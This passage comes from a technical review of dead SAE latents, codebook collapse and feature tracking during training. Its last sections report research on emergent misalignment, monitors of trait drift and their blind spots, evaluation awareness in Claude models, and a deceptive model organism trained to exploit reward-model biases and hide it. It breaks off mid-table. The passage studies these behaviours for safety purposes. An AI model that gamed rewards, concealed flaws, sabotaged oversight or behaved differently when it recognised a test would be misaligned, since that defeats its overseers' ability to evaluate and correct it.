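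They recommend the geometric median as the center because a few extreme tokens can distort the ordinary average. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead without centering, 92% with the ordinary average, and none with the geometric median.

The main exception was Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 73% of latents were dead at the start of training even after centering, and about 58% were dead at the end. Just four of its 4,096 principal components, the main directions in which activations vary, account for 99% of the variance, and latents aligned with those directions almost always outcompete the others. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, eliminated the deaths, but it also gives minor directions as much weight in the SAE as major ones. Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about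 2% of the number of dimensions, a level that the collapsed layer 11 of Pythia-160M reached by the end of training.

Dead latents also leave concepts out of the dictionary. On ESM3, an SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73 of 187 known biological concepts well without centering and 127 with it. The SAE without centering therefore missed at least 54 concepts that the model represented. A tracking study that used it would have no onset, loss or censored time for those concepts. Probing for a fixed list of concepts would reveal such gaps, because the probes would detect some concepts that have no matching latent.

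### When γ drifts between checkpoints

A tracking study that trains a new SAE at each checkpoint could record false deaths if γ changes between checkpoints. Suppose γ rises from 3 to 5 while the model's concepts stay the same. By the top-k formula, the number of latents that can fire at the start of SAE training falls from about 1,300 of 8,192 to about 480. If training is too short for the dead latents to revive, many features will seem to have vanished. At γ = 20, reversing the top-k deaths took about 200,000 steps of 4,096 inputs, or about 800 million inputs. The standard SAEs that Stecher and colleagues used were trained on less than 1/6,000 as many.

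Nobody seems to have tracked γ across checkpoints, but some indirect evidence suggests it could change. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) studied how extreme activations, which can be 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and nearly constant across inputs, develop in Pythia models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found a sizable number of outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B from step 3,000 onward. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as concentrated at a single token position. They would therefore affect the average over all tokens much less than outliers present on every token.

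Fine-tuning might change γ too. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that fine-tuning reduced the largest variance of any dimension in Pythia-160M from 32.7 to 9.9 on average. If the mean stayed the same, this would raise γ.

This problem seems minor in the finished Pythia models. Even without centering, only 10% of latents were dead at the start in the Pythia-410M layer that Simon and colleagues list, and 4% in the Pythia-70M layer. Earlier checkpoints could be different.

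Calculating γ takes one pass over a sample of activations, so a tracking study could report it for every checkpoint. If latent deaths jump where γ jumps, researchers should retrain the SAEs on both sides of the jump, starting each bias at its own checkpoint's center. They should also reset the bias when using a warm start, because the inherited bias was fitted to the previous checkpoint.

### Feature starvation

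Another possible cause of dead latents is overlap between the dictionary's directions. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that when many latents point in similar directions, a few of them activate repeatedly and keep the rest from activating. Their alternative, AEN-SAE, is less sensitive to overlap because it replaces top-k selection with two penalties, one that adapts to how active each latent has been and another on squared outputs.

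| Data | Active latents per input, approximately | Dead, top-k | Dead, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with heavy overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

AEN-SAE usually left fewer latents dead, but it reconstructed the language models' activations less well. In the first Llama comparison, it explained 20% of the variance, while the top-k SAE explained 51%. Chaudhry and colleagues trained both types without an auxiliary loss, so current practice would probably give better top-k figures.

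In the artificial experiment, overlap also gives the data a large mean, because the overlapping directions all share one component and feature strengths are always positive. With 16 active features per input and strengths between 1 and 3, γ is about 9, compared with about 0.1 when there is no overlap. For a top-k SAE with 1,024 latents, the formula from Simon and colleagues then implies that about 95% are dead before training starts. This is close to the 97.7% that Chaudhry and colleagues found after training, so the mean may explain most of the result. Repeating the experiment with the bias started at the mean would show how much overlap matters by itself.

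Chaudhry and colleagues also think some of the silent latents in Llama are due to limited data, because the SAE may not see enough examples of very specialized concepts during training.

### Latents that fire less often than the window

If a latent fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it stays silent for a window of N tokens, and so looks dead, is (1 − p)^N, or about exp(−pN). Simon and colleagues counted a latent as dead after 256,000 silent inputs during training and 100,000 in their final evaluation, while Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. The chance of a false death under each rule is:

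| How often the latent fires | 100,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 37% | 8% | Almost 0 |
| Once in 1 million | 90% | 77% | Under 0.01% |
| Once in 10 million | 99% | 97% | 37% |

Real text probably makes false deaths more common than this, because mentions of a rare concept tend to cluster in a few documents.

The window also affects the formula for ReLU deaths, through C. At γ = 15, extending the window from 1,000 inputs to a million lowers the predicted share only from 42% to 38%. At γ = 2, it lowers the share from 6% to 0.9%.

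In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. When the SAEs used few active latents per input, some latents that counted as dead still fired occasionally, but far too rarely for the window to detect. These latents were probably not detectors for rare features, because even the rarest feature was set to occur about once in 2,000 samples, and the researchers checked a million. They suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. In a real language model, where nobody knows how common each feature is, a latent that almost never fires could be either a failed one or an accurate detector for something rare.

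Short windows can create false revivals as well. Chaudhry and colleagues define a recovery rate:

R = latents silent in the last window but active in this one / latents silent in the last window

The recovery rate is the interval hazard of revival. A latent that fires on one token in a million, measured in windows of a million tokens, is silent in 37% of windows and has a 63% chance of firing in the window after each silent one. A group of such latents would have a recovery rate of 63% even though none of them had changed. Chaudhry and colleagues used windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, which largely avoids this problem for latents that fire at this rate, but not for much rarer ones.

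A latent can also seem to disappear because the test text has changed. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on medical texts. To be scored, a latent had to fire on several texts in the training collection and be among the 20 strongest on at least one evaluation text. In the original collection, 2,379 latents qualified, but in five other medical collections the number ranged from 1,779 to 2,336.

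Researchers can check for these errors by repeating the count on the same text with windows of several lengths. If the number of deaths keeps falling as the window grows, some of the latents counted as dead are active, but rarely. To test a latent for a particular rare concept, text chosen to contain that concept works better than a longer window.

### Resampling and reused indices

Early SAE researchers mostly treated dead latents as a training problem. One of their remedies, resampling, periodically overwrites the weights of dead latents. In a recent version from *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the algorithm picks a random input for each dead latent and calculates the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It points the latent's decoder in the direction of that part and sets the encoder weights to the same direction, scaled by 0.1.

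Another early remedy, ghost gradients, gave silent latents an artificial gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the method helped somewhat with deaths caused by training but did not fix those caused by a large mean. They suspect this is because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score falls. At a score of −10, it would be multiplied by exp(−10), or about 0.00005.

Resampling can distort measured lifetimes because a latent keeps its index but loses its old meaning. Suppose latent 512 represents France, stops activating, and represents contracts after resampling. A study that identifies features by index would record that the France feature went dormant and then revived, when that feature ended and a new one took its index. This could happen in a crosscoder or in a series of SAEs with warm starts.

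The best safeguard is to log every overwritten index and the step when it was overwritten, so that analysts can end the old lineage there. Without a log, they can look for a sudden change in a latent's decoder direction together with a completely different set of top-activating texts. Vector quantization has the same problem when training replaces unused codes.

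## Codebook collapse in vector quantization

Vector quantization replaces each activation with one entry, called a code, from a learned list called a codebook. Engineers mainly use the method to compress images and audio, but some interpretability researchers treat each code as a concept. In codebook collapse, most inputs map to a few codes while the rest go unused. The network that produces the activations usually trains at the same time as the codebook, so collapse shows what can happen to a learned dictionary when the activations it represents keep changing.

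### One code per activation

Suppose a codebook has four codes: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (0, 4) and D at (4, 4). An encoder network turns a patch of an image into the activation (3, 0.5). The nearest code is B, so a decoder network receives (4, 0) and tries to rebuild the patch from it. The squared error of this replacement is 1.25. Training then moves the chosen code part of the way towards the activation z:

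c_B ← c_B + η(z − c_B)

With an update rate η of 0.1, B moves to (3.9, 0.05). A, C and D stay where they are.

Picking the nearest code is a discrete step, so it gives the encoder no useful gradient. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if the code had not replaced the encoder's output. The encoder can then learn, but its activations keep changing during training.

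### How a moving encoder strands codes

Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Stationarity* that encoder drift, the shift in the encoder's activations during training, is the fundamental cause of collapse. Each update to the encoder's weights shifts the activations of all inputs, but only the chosen codes are updated to follow them.

Suppose every activation drifts downward by 0.01 per step, and each update moves a code a tenth of the way towards its input. One input starts at code B and appears at every step. Another starts at code D and appears once every 50 steps. B trails its input by at most 0.1. D's input moves 0.5 between appearances, so the gap just before each update grows from 0.5 to 0.95, then 1.36, on its way towards 5. Meanwhile, B stays about 3.9 from D's input because both are moving down. At step 750, the gap between D and its input reaches 3.97, and B becomes the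 nearer code. D loses its only input and gets no more updates.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, add that collapse can feed itself. Once D is stranded, B has to stand in for an activation 3.9 away. The straight-through estimator uses the gradient at the code instead of at the activation, which causes an error of about

JᵀHε

Here ε is the gap between the code and the activation, J describes how the encoder's output depends on its weights, and H is the curvature of the training loss. A larger gap can therefore give the encoder worse gradients, which may cause more drift and leave more codes unused.

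### Tests of the drift explanation

*NSVQ* tested whether collapse happens only because codes are poorly initialized. It trained an encoder and decoder without quantization, placed the codes at the centers of clusters of activations, and then turned quantization on. The share of codes in use still fell as the encoder changed.

They also multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. Without protection, higher rates caused more drift, a collapse in code use and much worse reconstructions. They repeated the test with two protections, which pulled nearby unchosen codes towards each activation and replaced unused codes. Drift still increased, but code use and reconstruction quality stayed nearly stable. This is good evidence that drift can cause collapse when the codes don't adapt quickly enough to the changing activations.

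*Beyond Stationarity* offers weaker evidence from batch sizes. Larger batches update more codes per step, so they should reduce collapse, and they did improve reconstructions. But the experiment reports reconstruction quality, not code use, and larger batches could improve reconstructions for other reasons.

Several remedies keep nearly all codes in use. *NSVQ* compares them on ImageNet photographs, using a codebook of 65,536 codes. The last column, rFID, measures how much the statistics of reconstructed images differ from those of the originals, so lower is better.

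| Method | How codes move | Codes used | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Only chosen codes move | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| SimVQ | One shared linear layer transforms the whole codebook | 100% | 2.39 |
| NSVQ, first stage without replacement | Nearby unchosen codes also move | 99.1% | 2.58 |
| NSVQ, first stage | As above, and active codes replace unused ones | 100% | 2.24 |
| Full NSVQ | As above, then the encoder is frozen late in training | 100% | 2.10 |

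*Beyond Stationarity* also introduces TransVQ, which transforms the whole codebook with a small transformer network. On celebrity faces, with the largest codebook tested, TransVQ used every code and had an rFID of 13.70, compared with 14.37 for SimVQ.

Replacing underused codes is the simplest remedy for collapse, but the rules vary. NSVQ overwrites an unused code with a slightly noisy copy of an active one. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) use an average of recent activations to reset any code that received fewer than two inputs over ten batches. This improved reconstruction in both designs they tested.

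### Collapse without drift

Codebook collapse also has causes other than drift. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, attribute it to a mismatch between where the activations and the codes are. They simulated activations from a fixed distribution, which ruled out drift, and existing methods still did poorly when the codes started far from the activations.

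*A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares codebooks trained on the activations of a frozen image encoder. Ordinary vector quantization used only 0.2% of 65,536 codes, even though the encoder could not drift. This also suggests that drift is better seen as one way to create a mismatch than as the fundamental cause of all collapse.

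The remedy that follows from this account is to penalize the distance between the two distributions. If both are normal and one-dimensional, the penalty is

W = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the codes. If the activations have a mean of 5, the codes have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then W is 5. Reducing W moves all the codes, including those that no input has chosen. With the same frozen encoder, this method used 99.6% of the codes.

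A tracking study that initialized each checkpoint's codebook from the previous one could face a similar mismatch. The codes would start where the activations used to be, and rarely chosen codes might never move close to the new activations.

### Why the share of codes used is not enough

A codebook can use every code and still be close to collapse. Fang, Guo and colleagues therefore report two measures, usage U and perplexity C:

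U = number of codes chosen at least once / K

C = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

K is the number of codes, and p_k is the share of inputs assigned to code k. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of codes. It ranges from 1, when one code takes everything, to K, when all codes are equally common. For 1,000 inputs and four codes:

| Inputs assigned to A, B, C and D | Usage | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 100% | 4.00 |
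| 997, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 1.02 |
| 810, 64, 63, 63 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 500, 500, 0, 0 | 50% | 2.00 |

In the second row, nearly all the inputs map to A, but usage is still perfect. The last two rows have the same perplexity, although one has two unused codes and the other has none, so a study needs both measures.

Codebook usage and perplexity, even together, don't show whether the codes are close to the activations they represent. Suppose half of all activations are at 0 and half are at 10, and the two codes are at 4 and 6. Usage is 100% and perplexity is 2, the maximum, but every activation has a squared error of 16. Codes at 0 and 10 would give the same usage and perplexity with no error.

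A quantizer that uses more of its codes can still have a worse reconstruction FID (rFID). In one comparison by Fang, Guo and colleagues, all methods quantized the same activations with 4,096 codes. A method that updates codes with moving averages used 99.9% of them and had an rFID of 1.69, while ordinary vector quantization used only 38.2% but had a better rFID of 1.25. Across 13 quantizers in the *Rate-Distortion* study, rFID had a rank correlation of 0.996 with quantization error and only −0.54 with codebook usage.

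### Codes as concepts

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built codebooks into language models with up to 410 million parameters. They replaced each activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it and fine-tuned the models to work with these sums. In a small model trained on sequences from a 100-state machine, with k set to 1, they found codes that identified individual states with 97.1% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping in another state's codes made the model predict as if the machine were in that state.

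Later work has mostly left the model unchanged. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) trained a codebook on a frozen model's activations and treated the tokens assigned to each code as a concept. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) found that the word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one.

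In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) found that the codes of a system trained in the game-like environment Crafter were inconsistent, not guaranteed to be unique, and of limited help in separating concepts. If two codes stand for the same concept, one can disappear without the system losing the concept.

The meaning of a code's lifetime depends on whether the codebook is part of the model. In the models that Tamkin and colleagues built, codes are part of the computation, so a code that is no longer chosen stops affecting the output, though another code may still represent its concept. Yu and colleagues use a separate codebook as a measuring tool, so a code can die while the model keeps the feature, as with an SAE latent.

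A code can be out of date even while it is in use. Yu and colleagues update codes with moving averages, in which a batch from 100 updates ago still has 37% of the weight of the newest batch. After training, they therefore recalculate each concept's vector from the activations currently assigned to it. A study that tracks features during training could do the same at every checkpoint.

### How unused codes differ from dead latents

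In an SAE, "Paris" can activate a city latent and a France latent together. If the France latent dies, the city latent can keep firing as before. In a codebook that assigns one code per activation, "Paris" must go to a single code. If that code is stranded, its inputs move to a neighbor, whose share rises and whose meaning may become broader. The shares add up to 1, so when one code's share falls, another's must rise. Codebooks that choose several codes at once, as most of those in *Codebook Features* do, are between these two cases.

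The timing of failure can also differ between codes and SAE latents. On a fixed model, many SAE latents are silent from the start, and others die or revive gradually. Drift can strand many working codes in a short time, because it affects them all and each lost code may add to it. But a change in the model between checkpoints could also silence many latents at once.

Replacing a code gives an old index a new meaning, as resampling does for latents. NSVQ's method also affects the code it copies. If 8% of inputs are assigned to a code for France and training copies that code into an unused index, the two near-identical codes might get about 4% each, halving the original code's share even though the model's representation of France had not changed.

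### Recording the lifetimes of codes

Nobody seems to have fitted survival curves to codes, but training logs could supply most of the data. Each replacement should count as the end of one code and the start of another under the same index. The log should also record the step at which the old code last received an input and which code was copied to replace it, to explain why the copied code's share of inputs fell.

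Replacement can also remove codes that still work. Suppose a code receives an average of three inputs per ten batches, independently and at random. It has a 20% chance of receiving fewer than two in any ten-batch window, which would trigger the reset rule that Reyhanian and Wiskott used. Over ten separate windows, the chance of at least one reset is 89%. Replacement also prevents an unused code from returning naturally. For both reasons, an analyst should record it as its own kind of ending.

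A code's share of inputs changes during training, so a Cox regression should update this covariate at each checkpoint, for example with the logarithm of the share at the previous checkpoint. Using the current share would be circular, because a code counts as lost when its share is zero. If drift leaves rare codes without inputs first, codes with larger shares should have lower hazards.

Two other measurements from *NSVQ* would be useful. Encoder drift is the typical change between checkpoints in the activations of a fixed set of inputs, and assignment churn is the share of those activations that switch codes. High churn with few unused codes would suggest that the codes survive but change meaning.

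Finally, the analysis should treat a collapse as one event shared by many codes, like the loss of many latents in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In the ImageNet comparison, VQGAN left about 64,600 codes unused, but all in a single training run.

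## Observations of safety-relevant concepts appearing and fading during training

Most of the features discussed so far represent things like plural nouns, sentence openers or repeated text. Concepts such as deception are usually too rare for the same tracking methods to pick up. Researchers therefore tend to choose such a concept in advance, find a direction or an SAE latent for it in one version of the model, and measure how active it is in other versions.

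Tracking a fixed direction through training can show that a model uses an existing concept more or less than before, but it is worse at showing that a new concept has formed. For example, if a researcher takes a deception direction from a model before fine-tuning, the model already represents deception, so a later rise along this direction doesn't show that the concept has just formed. If fine-tuning also creates a new feature at right angles to that direction, the new feature won't affect the measurements. A direction taken from the finished model can reveal a feature that was absent earlier, but it misses any that formed and vanished before the end. A crosscoder trained on both versions of the model could in principle cover both cases, though its sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to one version.

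### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, when GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

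Losing a feature created by safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning on incorrect data makes a model broadly misaligned, because this also happens to a model without that training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, because of problems in a few narrow areas. Afterward, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning.

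### The toxic persona latent

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. They then ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. The ranking combined results from nine models fine-tuned on obviously incorrect answers.

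They kept 1,000 latents from this ranking. To test whether each could cause misalignment, they steered the original GPT-4o by adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Within this limit, ten latents strongly increased misalignment. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

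The most effective latent activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satire. The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although Wang and colleagues had also used nine of the misaligned models to select it.

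Fine-tuning almost certainly increased the use of an existing concept. The latent has a recognizable meaning in pretraining text, and steering with it made GPT-4o misaligned without any fine-tuning, so both the concept and its power to change behavior existed beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to represent many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones. In their account, fine-tuning on incorrect answers strengthens the bad characters because they make such answers more likely, and the model then shows those characters' other behavior too.

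OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example, so this result suggests that the training drew on something already in the model. However, the SAE was trained on text the model had seen before fine-tuning, so it could easily have missed any new features that fine-tuning created.

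### Cases where the latent rose before the misalignment score

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect answers in a fine-tuning dataset of 6,000 examples:

| Data | Share of bad examples at which the latent had clearly risen | Share at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly incorrect health advice | 5% | 25% |

At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero. The latent was more sensitive than the behavioral test, but this does not show that it rises before the behavior during training, because each share was tested on a separate model after its own fine-tuning run. To find a lead time, researchers would need to measure both the latent and the behavior at several checkpoints in the same run. The score could also be zero because misaligned behavior was too rare for the test to detect.

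The second case was a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its toxic persona latent was more active than before, but the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. On other tests, the model showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The latent's activity may therefore have risen alongside bad behavior that the main test did not cover.

In both cases, the researchers had chosen the latent because they knew what behavior to look for. Wang and colleagues also ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A person could read through 100 latents, but the researchers would still have needed a test for the harmful behavior to confirm which ones cause harm.

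### Seven traits measured every ten steps

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked both internal changes and behavior through the same training runs, taking measurements every 10 steps. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, a lightweight method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

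Before fine-tuning, they extracted a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 sets of activations on each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

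d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

At each checkpoint k, they averaged the model's activations over 115 prompts that did not mention the traits, and calculated how far this average had moved along each direction:

Δs = (h̄_k − h̄₀) · d

Drift is the change in the projection onto a concept's direction, divided by the length of the original average activation. Dividing by length makes drift comparable across models, because activations in some models are about 80 times as long as in others. For example, if the projection onto the harmlessness direction falls from 12 to 9 and the original average has length 100, the drift is −0.03.

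For each model, Nghiem and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven drift values. The misalignment rate is the share of usable answers that GPT-4o scored below 30 for alignment, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if its rate was above 6%. The researchers trained the random forest on 48 runs on four datasets and tested it on 36 runs on three others.

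The test runs had 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). To allow for similarities between checkpoints from the same run, the researchers resampled whole runs, which gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.4–3.6% and 0.4–4.4%. Other ways of measuring the same checkpoints did worse:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
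|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change, found from the data | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits also affected how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed. It missed 36.9% with directions for seven unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, and 43.9% with random directions.

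The poor SAE result does not show that latents are bad for monitoring in general. Nghiem and colleagues passed the average change in activations through an SAE trained on the original model. SAEs learn to reconstruct activations from individual tokens, so an average change is an unusual input. Nghiem and colleagues also selected latents without using steering to find those that affect misalignment, which Wang and colleagues had done. A fairer comparison would calculate latent activations for each token before averaging them, and would include latents that steering had linked to misalignment.

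### How much warning the monitor gave

In 24 of the 36 test runs, the misalignment rate crossed 6%. The monitor raised its first alarm before the crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The average lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore describe the monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioral test.

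Because the checkpoints were 10 steps apart, the internal change in the 16 tied runs could have come almost 10 steps before or after the behavioral change. Saving checkpoints at every step would show which change came first.

The monitor's design also makes early warning less likely. The random forest learns to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect version would raise the alarm exactly at the crossing. All five false flags came in runs that later became dangerous. If these were the early alarms, they add up to 50 steps of warning, while the four misses add up to 40 steps of delay. The net 10 steps across 24 runs match the reported average of 0.4. The accuracy figures therefore probably count early warnings as errors. A monitor trained to predict behavior 20 or 50 steps ahead might give more notice, but it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise.

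### Separating danger from ordinary change

The 12 test runs that stayed safe all used the same dataset, which was meant to cause misalignment but did not, and usually changed the models little. These runs were therefore a weak test of whether the monitor could distinguish dangerous training from ordinary training.

Nghiem and colleagues ran a control experiment with a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question in the dataset, then fine-tuned each model separately on the dangerous and the safe answers. Misalignment was 7.4–26.4% with the dangerous answers and below 0.5% with the safe ones.

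Fine-tuning on safe answers still caused 72% as much drift as fine-tuning on dangerous answers in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. But the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% as high in Llama and 39% as high in Qwen, so it was responding to the pattern across the seven traits as well as the size of the change. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. The six checkpoints it missed had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, just above the threshold. This is good evidence that the monitor detects more than the general effects of fine-tuning.

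The monitor works less well when conditions differ from those it was trained on. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but leveled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning, so most of the change had happened by the first measurement. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers retrained it on data from that model, after which it missed 16.4%. The monitor needed less adjustment for Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model. Retraining did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

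The monitor also needs examples of dangerous training. When Nghiem and colleagues left out the datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. A company would therefore have to deliberately train some misaligned models before it could use the monitor to detect accidental ones.

Like the toxic persona latent, the monitor tracks existing concepts. All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning, so each trait is already present at the first checkpoint. A survival analysis of these data could estimate the time until misalignment crosses 6%, or until drift reaches some threshold, but neither would be the onset of a new feature. Treating the seven traits as separate events would also be risky, because three of them (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) were enough to reproduce the monitor's decisions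 on the test runs, and the traits that mattered most differed greatly between models.

### Evaluation awareness during post-training

Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety and capability report published with the model in 2025, compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model. One of its main subjects is evaluation awareness, or recognizing that a situation is a test.

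Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about equally well on others. It then ranked features by how much their average activation had increased between the early snapshot and the final model. On tests designed to tempt the model to misbehave, features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most:

| Feature | Artificial scenarios | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
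|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Discussions of rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
| Fictional content | – | 7th | – | – |

As training went on, the model's responses also more often included statements that it was being tested. Those statements would increase the activation of a feature that responded to them. For the artificial scenarios, however, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, before the model generated any text, so the model's statements can't explain the increase there.

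These features probably existed before the increase, since they have ordinary uses, such as recognizing false claims in a document, and feature activations changed very little on pretraining-style text. Anthropic suggests the model may have been able to recognize tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. But the artificial scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so some of the increase may be specific to that kind of prompt.

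Anthropic steered the final model away from these concepts to test whether they affected behavior. In 100 artificial scenarios, the unmodified model never took a misaligned action, and more than 80% of the time it said it was being tested. Suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness made these statements less frequent, and for some directions it raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. The effect was smaller in the research sabotage scenarios, and the model took no misaligned actions in the financial crime scenarios.

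In the early snapshot, suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated statements about being tested and increased misaligned actions more than in the final model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's behavior also improved for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. The same direction can therefore have different effects at different points in training, which activation levels alone would not reveal.

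With only two snapshots, these changes can be dated only to a single interval covering most of post-training.

### Later system cards

Anthropic monitored internal features more often while training Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a safety-related feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files about how its work would be scored.

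With such a system, a developer could record how often it flagged each feature at each stage of training. Those rates would be much more useful than individual examples for working out when changes happened. A rate could still rise because the tasks changed rather than the model, so the developer would also need to run a fixed set of prompts through every snapshot.

Anthropic reports that awareness of being graded increased during the training of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. It also found that this awareness varied between coding environments and was lower in deployment settings. The mix of environments would therefore affect any estimate of when the awareness began.

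Some other recent analyses describe only one version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. In a long simulated conversation with a user who needed emotional support, the descriptions repeatedly called the exchange a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. All these activations came from one early snapshot, so they suggest that the concept was active by then but don't show when it first appeared.

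Measurements of evaluation awareness also depend on the tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tried to tell test transcripts from real coding sessions using three directions related to testing and monitoring. This worked best when the test scenarios were entirely artificial, and failed when they were based on real sessions. If a developer made its tests more realistic halfway through training, measured awareness could fall because of the new tests alone.

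### Concealment features at three stages

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend looked for features related to concealment in a model deliberately trained to have hidden flaws. The model, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, first learned from documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. A second stage trained it to exploit those biases, and a third trained it to resist questions about doing so.

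Hoffend took 3,573 pairs of responses, in which one response concealed the behavior and the other confessed to it, and ran the same text through the model from each stage. The table shows how much more active four SAE features were on the concealing responses:

| Feature | After learning about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404, absent before training | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
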